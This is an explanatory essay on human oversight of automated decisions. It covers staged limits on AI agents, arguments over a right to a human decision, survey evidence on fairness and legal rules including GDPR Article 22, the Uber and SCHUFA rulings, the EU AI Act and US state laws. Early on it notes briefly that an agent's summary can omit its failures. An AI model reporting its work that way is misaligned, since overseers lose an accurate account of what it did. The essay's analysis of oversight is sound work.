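When an action can't be undone, a delay beforehand can help. Suppose the baker has an agent email 2,000 customers about a price change, and the agent gets the price wrong. Holding the emails for ten minutes achieves nothing if neither she nor a program checks them. But if the agent sends 20 and waits an hour before sending the rest, a customer may reply to ask about the price when the mistake has reached only 20 people. Like the position limit Knight lacked, the small first batch limits the harm even if nobody predicted what would go wrong.

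She could also check a sample of the agent's work each week in the computer's log, because an agent's summary can leave out its failures. This won't recall an email that has already been sent, but it can show her which permissions to tighten.

Limits are harder to define for agents than for markets. A market limit can be set on a number, such as a price or a position, but whether sending a file is routine or a serious leak can depend on who receives it. A classifier has to interpret the action, and it can be wrong in ways that a simple position limit can't.

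Stopping one agent usually delays one person, while halting a market affects everyone who wants to trade, so a user can accept more unnecessary stops than an exchange can. The exception is when an agent is halfway through a job. If it is moving customer records to a new database and has deleted the old copies of half of them, a sudden stop could leave the business unable to use either database. The agent should copy and check all the records before deleting any, so that a person can stop it at any time before the deletion without losing anything.

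## Do people have a claim to a human decision?

A person who can halt a trading program or an AI agent is there to prevent mistakes, so this reason for involving people weakens as machines improve. Suppose an employment office's algorithm and its officials each make the right decision about a training course in 90% of cases. A jobseeker refused by the algorithm may still feel that a person should have decided, even though an official would have been just as likely to be wrong. She might say that nobody listened to her, that the office treated her as a statistic, or that she can't find anyone who will take responsibility for the refusal.

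### Being heard

When a hearing brings out missing facts, the office can include the gain in accuracy in its comparison of error rates. But people also want to put their case to someone who understands it, whatever the result. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) lists the chance to take part and offer reasons as one interest that might justify such a right, but he concludes that it doesn't.

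Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, interviewed 21 holiday-rental hosts about a system that Amsterdam had designed, but not yet used, to help find illegal holiday rentals. Some said an AI system would give owners no chance to argue their case. One wanted to speak to "someone that can understand what I'm afraid of".

A language model can read an owner's explanation and reply at length. This may be enough if the purpose is to collect facts and the facts can change the result. But a sympathetic reply from a program may not give the owner what this interviewee wanted. Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms aren't ready to handle and may never be. They also observe that people often do badly when they review an algorithm's output.

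An official can hear someone's case without deciding it. The official could listen to the jobseeker, correct her file and run the algorithm again. That would address much of her complaint, unless she wants the official to weigh something the algorithm can't take into account.

### The right to be an exception

In *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, Cen and Raghavan (2022) make the complaint about being treated as a statistic more precise. They start from the fact that a rule can work well on average and still be wrong for some people, through no fault of their own. Nobody can list these people in advance, because anyone who could would correct the rule. They conclude that a decision-maker shouldn't presume that the rule fits a particular person. Before doing someone serious harm, it must take care to rule out that they are an exception, and the worse the harm, the more care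 it must take.

Human rules have exceptions too, but software can repeat the same mistake everywhere. Suppose a woman's CV looks odd because she spent years caring for a parent, and she applies to five employers. If each employer has its own recruiter, each recruiter overlooks such applicants half the time, and they judge independently, the chance that all five overlook her is about 3%. If all five employers use the same program, and it overlooks half of such applicants, the chance is 50%. Each employer still overlooks half of these applicants, but now they all overlook the same ones. Real recruiters share some prejudices, so the difference would be smaller in practice, and employers could also reduce it by using different programs.

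Cen and Raghavan propose considering individualisation, uncertainty and harm. Individualising a rule means giving it more of the relevant facts about a person. This usually helps, but it can leave the rule with too little evidence. If 40 of 400 past borrowers like the baker defaulted, her bank can be fairly confident that the risk of default for this group is between 7% and 13%. If the bank adds details about her until only ten past borrowers match, and one of them defaulted, the estimate is still 10%, but the true figure could plausibly be from under 1% to about 45%.

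Some uncertainty remains however much the decision-maker knows. A student's results at college will depend partly on the friends she makes and whether she takes a job, which are both still undecided when she applies. Cen and Raghavan write that treating a prediction as certain means holding her responsible for the performance of earlier students who resembled her. Their extreme example is a rule that decides at birth whether to lock someone up for life as a future murderer. Even if the rule used every fact available at birth, too much would remain unknown to justify the harm.

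They connect the right to dignity, meaning respect for what is particular about each person. This respect requires the decision-maker to weigh a person's circumstances when a lot is at stake, though it doesn't guarantee a favourable decision. The US Supreme Court required this in 1976 when it rejected automatic death sentences. A court can also violate the right without making a provable mistake. A defendant jailed before his hearing can't prove that he would have turned up, but he can ask whether the court was certain enough to jail him.

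None of this requires a human decision. Cen and Raghavan place the duty on both machines and the people who use them. An algorithm could meet it by passing uncertain cases to someone else. The bail judges who jailed people for having no telephone number arguably violated it. Cen and Raghavan do see one advantage in human judges, who can consider unexpected kinds of facts, while most algorithms accept only fixed inputs. Language models have narrowed this gap since 2022.

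### Someone who has to answer

A jobseeker may accept that a machine can be careful and still want a person to be responsible. A person can explain a refusal, admit it was wrong and, unlike a scorecard, face consequences for it. But having a person sign off doesn't guarantee this accountability, because an institution can blame a reviewer who had little control over the decision.

The jobseeker needs different people to answer for different faults. The director who chose the algorithm should answer for its aim, its threshold and its error rate. Having an official apply the same rules by hand wouldn't give the jobseeker a better defence of those choices. But the director probably knows nothing about this jobseeker's case, so someone also needs the time and authority to look into it and reverse the result.

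Huq retells a story from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil about Catherine Taylor, from Arkansas, who lost the chance of federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. Nobody found the error until one conscientious person investigated. Taylor needed someone who could reopen her case, but a human didn't have to make the first decision. An office can automate most cases and still provide this kind of accountability, as long as people can reach someone who can reopen theirs.

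### A better machine instead?

Huq examines four possible grounds for a right to a human decision: accuracy across the population, the person's interest in taking part and giving reasons, the lack of individual or reasoned judgement, and wider effects on society, such as shifts in power. He finds that none supports a general right. *A Right to a Better Decision*, The Regulatory Review's summary of his article, describes the aim as "better machines rather than their substitution with humans". Huq would give people a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", enforceable in court and covering due process, privacy and equality.

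His example of what people can lose is Flint, Michigan. In 2018 the city stopped using a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. Under pressure from the community, it went back to having people choose where to look, and they found defective pipes at a far lower rate. With a fixed budget for digging, a lower rate means that some households wait longer for a safe pipe, whether or not they wanted a person to make the decision.

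A right to have a person reconsider decisions can make them worse overall. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?* imagines mostly wealthy parents objecting to their children's grades, many of which are low but correct. Suppose an algorithm grades 1,000 students and gives 40 of them too low a mark. Parents appeal 100 grades, of which only five are wrong. If reviewers raise four of those five and also 20 of the 95 correct ones, the number of wrong grades rises from 40 to 56. The parents of the other 35 students marked too low never appealed. Appeals work better when people with a real grievance are much more likely than others to appeal, as in the benefits office with the missing letters. The article recommends looking at the tool's overall performance as well as individual cases.

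But good overall performance doesn't justify a wrong decision about someone who is an exception. The benefits office had a well-calibrated score and still refused 50 people who qualified. One of them needs her hospital letter added to her file, even if the score is right on average for people like her. Huq's right would help her only if its due process part included a practical way to add or correct facts.

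Huq accepts that machines should not decide where no measurable outcome captures what matters, or where the decision involves a moral judgement. But he regards machine decisions as feasible in welfare, hiring, bail and sentencing. Some of these decisions plainly include moral judgements, such as who deserves help, so people who accept his limits can still disagree about which decisions a machine should make.

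### What people choose for themselves

These arguments give little evidence of what people want when a decision is about them. In *Worse Than Human?*, Bambauer and Risch asked more than 4,000 Americans to imagine one of four decisions: whether they would win a coffee shop gift card, get a bank loan, join a trial of a promising treatment or have to pay a traffic fine. They randomly assigned each person a human or an algorithm to make the decision, described the cost, speed, accuracy and data use of both, and then let the person switch.

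The researchers' own summary, Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers?*, reports that people chose the algorithm 52.2% of the time. That figure depends heavily on which decisionmaker they were first assigned. Of those assigned an algorithm, 62% kept it, while 42% of those assigned a human switched to the algorithm. If everyone had started with a human, the study might have found that most people prefer humans.

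| What people knew | Share choosing the algorithm |
|---|---|
| Algorithm cost less or paid more | 61% |
| Both cost or paid the same | 43% |
| Algorithm was faster | 57% |
| Both were equally fast | 48% |

Accuracy also mattered. When one option had a high error rate and the other a low one, 74% of people chose the more accurate one. But some would give up accuracy for money. The share who chose an error-prone algorithm over a human of unknown accuracy rose from 26% when the price was the same to 42% when the algorithm offered a better price. Whether the decision-maker would see private information made no significant difference.

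Most people preferred a human decision when the algorithm had no advantage. When the two were otherwise equal and their error rates were unknown, 65% chose the human. Bambauer and Risch report similar figures when both had low error rates (60%) or high ones (64%). Brookings describes a nearly even split at equal accuracy, probably because it includes cases where the algorithm was cheaper or faster. Many of the people who preferred a human gave up that preference when the algorithm offered a better deal.

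### What people call fair

People can choose the cheaper option and still think it is unfair. In *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022) asked 1,598 Americans to rate, from 1 to 7, the fairness of procedures a government might use to search people for weapons, admit pupils to schools or place refugees. Each participant read about one procedure in all three settings and did not learn how any case turned out.

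| Procedure | Police searches | School admissions | Refugee placement | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine predicts, person also analyses every case | 5.02 | 5.29 | 5.29 | 5.20 |
| Person alone | 4.51 | 5.15 | 5.00 | 4.89 |
| Machine usually settles it, person sometimes checks | 4.74 | 4.86 | 4.94 | 4.84 |
| Machine alone, no override | 4.50 | 4.70 | 4.71 | 4.64 |

People liked the combination of a machine and a fully involved person best, partly because they thought it was the most accurate. They liked the machine alone least, even though they rated it about as accurate as a person. They still liked it less after Hermstrüwer and Langenbach adjusted for these accuracy ratings, which suggests a concern beyond accuracy. The concern is modest, though, because the best and worst procedures were only about half a point apart and even the machine alone scored above the middle of the scale.

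The procedure people rated fairest saves no work, because an official analyses every case. The procedure with occasional checks would save a lot of work, and people rated it about as fair as a person working alone. But participants could not tell whether the checks would catch any errors, so they might have been just as satisfied with a reviewer who approved whatever the machine produced.

Yurrita and colleagues tested reactions to the holiday rental system on another 223 people. In one version, the AI's output led straight to a warning letter. In the other, a civil servant evaluated the output and decided whether to send one. Participants rated the version with a civil servant as more able and more benevolent. Its average score for benevolence was still negative, at −0.49 on a scale from −3 to 3, compared with −1.68 for the AI alone.

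People who saw the decision-maker as able and principled tended to call the process fair. Seeing the decision-maker as benevolent made no clear difference once those two opinions were taken into account. A competent official who sticks to proper standards may therefore do more for perceived fairness than a friendly one, although the ratings can't show which opinion caused the other. The study didn't compare different kinds of official, such as a familiar caseworker and a stranger.

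### Why do the answers differ?

Bambauer and Risch asked people to choose for themselves and often told them that the algorithm was cheaper, faster or more accurate. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach asked people to judge a public procedure and gave no error rates or prices. The wording of their machine-only version also ruled out any human override, so people may have disliked the lack of an override more than the machine itself.

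The person's role matters too. Yurrita and colleagues cite two earlier studies that found no significant difference in perceived fairness between full automation and automation with a human supervisor. In one, the person supervised every decision, and in the other only those where the AI was unsure. The civil servant in the newer study had a larger role, which may be why people noticed the difference.

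The evidence conflicts on whether higher stakes make people prefer a human decision. In the survey by Bambauer and Risch, 56% wanted a person to decide the traffic fine, while 56% wanted an algorithm to decide the gift card. But Hermstrüwer and Langenbach describe a study by Araujo and co-authors in which people rated algorithms as fairer than humans when the consequences were severe.

Whether people prefer a human decision may depend on which human they imagine. In the policing scenario, an officer working alone scored no better than the machine, while the school admissions board scored much better. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach also cite an experiment by Miller and Keiser, in which black participants preferred red-light cameras to a police officer after seeing a picture suggesting that few officers in the town were black. Someone who expects an official to be prejudiced has good reason to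 prefer a machine.

The type of task can also reverse the preference. Nagtegaal found that public employees thought human decisions were fairer for complex tasks that are hard to quantify, and algorithmic decisions were fairer for simple ones.

Some of these reactions would change with better information. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) lists five causes of algorithm aversion: a desire for control, moral or emotional discomfort, a belief that human experts have unique knowledge, ignorance of why algorithms do well, and a tendency to forgive human errors more readily. An office can reduce ignorance by publishing error rates. But showing someone that the algorithm is accurate won't stop her from wanting control, because her objection isn't about accuracy.

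Even a well-informed preference for a human decision isn't automatically a right to one. Bambauer and Risch's participants made choices that affected only themselves. But if a jobseeker insists on an official and the next person has to wait another week as a result, the office has to consider them both. It could let each applicant choose between an official and an algorithm, stating the wait and the error rate for each. Since people tend to keep the default, it should ask them to choose without preselecting either option.

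### Is comfort worth some errors?

People may also be more willing to use an algorithm if they can change its output. Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* describes an experiment by Sele and Chugunova, who asked 292 students at the technical university ETH to predict how other people had done in a maths test. Participants could take an estimate from a statistical model or from a person. They knew the two were equally accurate on average, but not that the researchers had chosen almost identical estimates.

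When participants had to accept the algorithm's estimate unchanged, 66% chose the algorithm. When they could adjust the estimate, the share rose by seven percentage points, and they felt more confident in their predictions. But their adjustments made the predictions less accurate. They were less likely to change an estimate that was badly wrong than one that was slightly wrong, so they did poorly at correcting large errors, which is why most institutions want a human reviewer.

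Higher uptake can sometimes make up for such errors. Suppose an office's algorithm is wrong in 10% of cases and its officials, deciding without it, are wrong in 20%. If they use it for 66% of cases and can't change the result, 13.4% of all decisions are wrong. Letting them adjust the output raises its use to 73% but also raises the error rate in those cases to 12%, so 14.2% of all decisions are wrong. Allowing adjustments would reduce total errors only if the error rate in those cases stayed below about 11%. In the experiment, greater use of the algorithm couldn't improve accuracy because the human advice was just as good.

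The students felt more comfortable, but their predictions were about other people. In an employment office, officials would gain the confidence while jobseekers suffered the extra errors. That is hard to justify unless the jobseekers also benefit.

People might have a claim to a human decision. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach cite research showing that people who think a procedure is fair are more likely to see authority as legitimate and to comply with it. A jobseeker who trusts the office may keep going to appointments after a refusal instead of giving up. If that happens often enough, a slightly less accurate process that people trust more could leave jobseekers better off. An office would have to measure this effect, because a higher fairness rating doesn't show that anyone found work.

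The office would also have to tell jobseekers how human review affects accuracy. If they know that a reviewer raises the error rate from 10% to 12% and some still want one, those jobseekers have accepted the risk for themselves. The office can't claim that anyone agreed to the extra errors if it advertises human review without disclosing the figures. It may be able to avoid those errors by having an official explain decisions, listen to objections and reopen a case when new facts appear, without leaving the official free to adjust every score.

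### Room to question and reshape the decision

A good reviewer may still be asking the wrong question for the jobseeker. Suppose the algorithm predicts that she will find work soonest after a warehouse course, but she wants to train as a care worker. The reviewer can confirm the prediction and tell her what she would have to change to qualify for another course, but neither step lets her ask why finding work quickly should be the aim.

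Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues that research on human oversight has concentrated on the professional who uses the AI and neglected the person whose life the decision affects. Researchers ask whether a judge or caseworker exercises sound judgement, but Ji also wants to know whether the person affected has a chance to understand, question and reshape the decision. Ji finds a similar gap in research on recourse, which studies how people can turn an unfavourable result into a favourable one after someone has already decided what counts as favourable.

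The paper is mainly about life-shaping choices, such as choosing a career, that people may face while still working out what they want. Picking from a ranked list of suitable jobs can look like a free choice even though the system has hidden some possibilities and made others seem realistic. Ji thinks this is most dangerous for disadvantaged people, who have less money to experiment and fewer trusted people to guide them. He offers no data on how often this happens.

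Two of Ji's recommendations would be easy to try in an employment office. Ji recommends that systems acknowledge the limits of prediction, so the office could tell the jobseeker that its estimate covers how soon she will find work, not whether she will want to stay. He also asks institutions to repair the loss when their guidance fails. If she takes the warehouse course and it does not lead to a job, the office could hold a place for her on the care course instead of sending her to the back of the queue.

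The argument applies less well to the baker's loan. She can correct her file and dispute the bank's threshold, but she can't reasonably expect the bank to ignore whether she'll repay. Course places are also limited, so giving one jobseeker a place means refusing another. The office can let a jobseeker state her own aim and give it weight in her case, but it has to decide how much such aims count for everyone on the list.

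## What does the law require of the human in the loop?

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives a jobseeker in the European Union a limited legal right to involve a person in a decision. Britain rewrote its own version of Article 22 in 2025, the EU has added rules on how people must supervise AI, and several American states now reserve certain decisions for people.

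### Decisions based "solely" on automation

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. One example in the preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. An institution may still fully automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

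When an institution relies on a contract or consent to automate a decision, the person affected can insist on human intervention, give their side and contest the result. These rights apply after the decision, so a bank with the baker's explicit consent could refuse her loan in a second, as long as someone at the bank will then listen to her objection.

The word "solely" creates a loophole. If a person takes a real part in the decision, Article 22 doesn't apply, and the baker loses her right under it to contest the result. A reviewer who approves everything could leave her with less protection than full automation would. Ireland's privacy regulator, the Data Protection Commission, says in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* that processing is automated when it happens "without human intervention". Read literally, that would let a bank avoid the rule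 by having a clerk click once.

### Uber's reviewers

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected that reading in April 2023. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts and argued that employees had checked the software's findings first. A lower court accepted this, but the appeal court found that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act", according to Fountain Court Chambers, a set of London barristers. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that Uber's staff had no personal contact with the drivers and never heard their side. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports that Uber had told the drivers the decision was final.

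The drivers also won the right to information about how Uber had reached its decisions. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that Uber couldn't cite trade secrets to withhold information needed to explain those decisions. In October 2023 a court found that Uber had failed to comply and ordered it to pay €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay.

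The ruling gives other institutions some idea of what a court will examine, such as whether anyone spoke to the person affected. It doesn't specify how long a review must last or how often a reviewer must disagree with the software, and courts in other EU countries don't have to follow it.

### When the score is the decision

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA judgment, the EU's highest court, the CJEU, dealt with a different way around Article 22. SCHUFA is a German credit bureau. After a lender refused a woman a loan because of negative information from SCHUFA, she asked the bureau what data it held about her and told it to delete entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and explained its methods in general terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

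Feldman made the same point about American lenders in 1997. But the German court handling the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer's loan application. The CJEU ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it.

If only the lender, and not SCHUFA, had counted as the decision-maker, the woman would have had nobody to ask for an explanation. SCHUFA knew how it had calculated the score, but the lender generally wouldn't know. The judgment also describes Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so an institution can break it even if nobody objects.

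A bank clerk's signature therefore doesn't necessarily show that the clerk made the decision. If a bank refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores, the score is clearly decisive, even if a clerk signs each letter. If the bank's officers read the applicants' accounts and lend to 40 of the 100, it is much harder to say that the score determines the outcome. The court didn't specify where the line falls between these two cases.

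The EU may soon change Article 22 of the GDPR. Amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025 would let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reported in summer 2026 that the GDPR amendments were still under negotiation.

### The AI Act, duty by duty

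The GDPR mainly covers the rights of the person a decision is about. The EU's AI Act regulates how companies build and use AI, with the strictest duties for systems it classes as high-risk. These include many that score people for credit, select job applicants or assess claims for public benefits. The Act applies to them even if a person makes the final decision.

Its main rule on human oversight, set out in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build in safeguards or specify measures for the deployer, the institution that uses the system, to take. These measures must suit the system's risks, how independently it operates and the setting in which it is used.

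As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must enable the people overseeing the system to do five things:

- **Understand and monitor it.** They must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly. A loan officer might need to know, for example, that its scores are less reliable for people who have just become self-employed.
- **Remain aware of automation bias.** The Act names this tendency explicitly and treats it as a particular concern when a system makes recommendations to people.
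- **Interpret the output.** An officer who sees "12" needs to know whether it means a 12% chance of default or 12 points on a scorecard.
- **Decide against it.** They must be able to ignore the system or to override or reverse its output in any particular case.
- **Stop it.** A stop button or similar procedure must bring the system to a halt in a safe state.

The duty on automation bias is weaker than it sounds, because people can be aware of the bias and still show it. In the aviation research, training people about the bias reduced only some of their errors. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias. For example, a provider can put a warning on the screen, but the bank sets each officer's caseload.

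The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A regulator might count time as support, which could help a reviewer who has too little of it, but the article doesn't set a maximum caseload. Article 14 also doesn't protect staff from managers who punish them for overriding the system.

A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people at a distance, for instance by their faces. The deployer can't act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each wrongly accepts 30% of false matches, and their errors are independent, both will accept only 9%. If the second person copies the first, the figure remains 30%. Governments can exempt police, border and asylum authorities when they consider the requirement disproportionate.

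### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

The duties for high-risk systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026. Shortly before then, the EU passed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that postponed Article 14 without changing its text. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, the duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

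Systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt until someone significantly changes their design. A private bank that introduces a scoring system in November 2027 could therefore keep using it for years without having to comply with Article 14. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design stays the same.

The Omnibus also loosened a more general duty to train staff. Organisations must now support their staff's understanding of AI but needn't guarantee any particular level, under the new wording reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A separate rule still requires people who oversee high-risk systems to be competent and trained.

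### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with four new articles, which took effect on 5 February 2026 (Leiu, 2026, *Automated decision-making*). The main change is that an institution no longer needs one of the three grounds to automate a significant decision, unless it uses sensitive data.

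The amended British text of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) instead requires the institution to tell people about the decision and let them respond to it, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A British lender can therefore refuse the baker automatically without her consent, but it must give her a way to reach a person afterwards.

The new text also defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test must consider how far profiling, such as a credit score, determined the result. With Parliament's approval, a minister could make the test stricter or easier to pass by issuing regulations that say certain kinds of involvement do or don't count as meaningful.

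The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's privacy regulator, published draft guidance titled *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). According to a summary by the legal publisher Chambers and Partners, the ICO expects a person to be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and to have the authority to change it. By that standard, an official who only hears appeals isn't involved in the original decision, though she may provide the human intervention that the law requires afterwards.

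In a draft impact assessment, the ICO (2026) reports evidence that organisations apply the test of meaningful human involvement inconsistently. Edwin Coe, a London law firm, expected the final guidance later in 2026, followed by a code of practice that the ICO is legally required to write.

### Doctors and bosses in the United States

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22, but some states bar machines from making particular decisions. Under California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, an algorithm may not deny, delay or change care on the ground that it isn't medically necessary. Only a doctor or another qualified clinician can decide that, after considering the patient's medical history and circumstances. Arizona's HB 2175, in force since mid-2026, requires an insurer's medical director to review each such denial individually and use independent medical judgement.

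Both laws require a doctor and specify what the doctor must do, which targets the kind of batch signing that former Cigna employees reported. But a signature looks much the same whether or not the doctor considered the patient's history, so enforcement depends on someone investigating how the doctors work.

California's SB 947 also bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to fire or discipline a worker, according to the California State Senate's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026). CBS News reported that Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026. Its requirements begin on 1 July 2027, according to CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026).

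SB 947 also covers cases where a person makes the final decision but relies mainly on the system. According to the California State Senate's *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours* (2026), someone must then review and corroborate the decision, and the worker can ask to see the data behind it. If software reports that a warehouse worker keeps missing her targets, her manager could hardly corroborate this by rereading the report. He might check whether her scanner was broken or ask her what happened.

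### What became of Colorado's AI Act?

Colorado passed a much broader law in 2024, which was due to take effect on 30 June 2026. It would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk AI and to assess its effects every year. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement of the law on 27 April. On 14 May, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189.

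Colorado's new AI law drops the duty of care and the yearly assessments in the 2024 law it replaced, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* describes the new law as mainly about transparency, notice, record-keeping and human review. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

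Colorado's new AI law takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). The law avoids the loophole in Article 22 because it applies whenever a tool "materially influences" an important decision, so a company can't escape it just by adding a person who approves whatever the tool recommends.

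### Four points of comparison

| Rule | When must a person be involved? | What must they know? | What power must they have? | Must anyone test whether review changes outcomes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | On request, after a fully automated decision based on contract or consent | Not specified | To intervene when the person contests the decision | No |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | While a high-risk system is in use, but not necessarily in each decision | The system's limits, how to read its output, and automation bias | To ignore, override, reverse or stop it | No, though oversight must be effective |
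| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | On request, after a fully automated decision | Not specified | To intervene when the person contests the decision | No |
| California and Arizona insurance laws | Before each denial on medical grounds | Medicine and, in California, the patient's history and circumstances | To make the decision | No |
| California SB 947 | Before a worker is fired or disciplined | Enough to corroborate the system's finding | To make the final decision | No, but workers can request the data |

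The American insurance laws are strictest about when a person must act, and the AI Act is most detailed about what that person must understand. None of these rules requires an institution to plant known mistakes in a reviewer's work or to measure how many the reviewer catches.

The GDPR's nearest equivalent to such a test is its accountability principle, which requires an institution to be able to demonstrate that it complies. A bank that claims its decisions aren't solely automated may have to prove it. Records showing that reviewers opened files, spoke to applicants and sometimes changed the result would help, though they wouldn't show that the changes were right.

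### A clerk who approves 500 refusals a day

Suppose a clerk at an online lender has to approve 500 refusals in a 400-minute working day, which gives her 48 seconds for each. She sees the applicant's name, the score and the recommended refusal. She can reverse the refusal, but she has to explain each reversal to her manager, and she makes about two a day.

A 48-second review can be meaningful, depending on what she has to check. If the lender refused all 500 applicants because they were under 18, she would have plenty of time to check each date of birth. But if the refusals depend on a judgement about each applicant's finances, she can do little more than confirm that the score is below the threshold.

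In the EU, a court that followed the Amsterdam ruling would probably treat these refusals as solely automated. The lender would then need a contract, a law or explicit consent as its legal ground. If it relied on a contract or consent, it would also need a person to handle objections. If the score came from a credit bureau and the lender relied heavily on it, the bureau would need its own legal ground.

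The lender might do better to drop the 500 approvals. If 5% of the refused applicants objected, the clerk would have 25 cases a day. At ten minutes each, they would take 250 minutes, leaving her time to telephone some of the applicants. If the lender had a valid ground for automating, giving her fewer cases would make it easier to comply with Article 22, but the lender would still have to make objecting easy.

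In Britain, the lender could make this change without one of the three grounds. A benefits office that used claimants' health records would find this harder, because the stricter rules for sensitive data would apply. It would need explicit consent or another special justification before leaving the decision entirely to a machine.

The AI Act doesn't require the clerk to approve each refusal either. Once it applies to the lender's system, she must be able to understand and override the software, and the lender must give her the training, authority and support she needs. A regulator could argue that a quota of 500 denies her that support. But the regulator can't rely on these duties if the lender introduced its system before 2 December 2027 and hasn't significantly changed the design.

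If the clerk worked for a health insurer in California and the refusals were on medical grounds, she could approve them only if she were a qualified clinician. A doctor in her place would also need time to consider each patient's history. At five minutes per case, the insurer would need about six doctors for the 500 refusals. If the 500 were instead disciplinary warnings at a large California employer that relied mainly on software, someone would have to corroborate each one once SB 947 took effect.

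Colorado's new law would probably cover the lender even if the clerk's review was meaningful, because the score would materially influence the result. The lender would have to tell applicants about the tool and keep records, but it would no longer have to assess the system's effects every year.

None of these rules would require the lender to find out how many of the 500 refusals were wrong. If 25 were, the clerk's two daily reversals would correct at most 8% of the mistakes. The lender could give her a manual, a warning about automation bias and an override button without improving that figure. An audit of 200 refusals, at ten minutes each, would take one person five working days.
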